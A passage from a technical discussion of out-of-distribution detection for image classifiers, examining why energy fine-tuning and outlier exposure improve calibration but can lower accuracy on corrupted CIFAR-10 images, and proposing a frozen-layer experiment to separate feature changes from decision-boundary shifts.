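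Calibration can improve even as accuracy falls. After energy fine-tuning with ImageNet-RC, the network made more mistakes than before, but it was no longer overconfident on average. Its average entropy on altered CIFAR-10 images was 1.05. With ten classes, this means that its average confidence was at most about 0.77, slightly below its 79.0% accuracy on noisy images.

In theory, outlier exposure need not change the classifier's answers. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived that it mixes the class probabilities with an even split across classes, which leaves the most likely class the same. Training for lower confidence does not always harm accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues trained networks with two penalties on certainty about familiar images and found no consistent difference in accuracy, although this training gave the best-calibrated raw probabilities under shift on most datasets.

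If accuracy falls, the order of the logits must therefore have changed. Training on outliers can cause this by changing the features, so that a compressed picture of a cat activates features the network has learned to associate with outliers, and the last layer no longer classifies it as a cat. It can also move the boundaries between classes. When the classes have nearly equal predicted probabilities, the correct one may lead by only a percentage point, so a small error in what the network has learned is enough to reverse the order.

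The results with TIN-597 suggest that changed features caused the extra errors, since energy fine-tuning hardly flattened the predictions and most of those errors came from a few kinds of corruption. Methods that leave the trained weights alone also seem safer. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for several detectors that adjust a trained network's internal signals. Their accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images stayed about the same on average, although one version did better on some corruptions, such as changed contrast, and worse on others.

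A direct test would be to freeze every layer except the last and then train on the outliers. The features could not change, so any remaining loss of accuracy on altered images would have to come from the decision boundaries.
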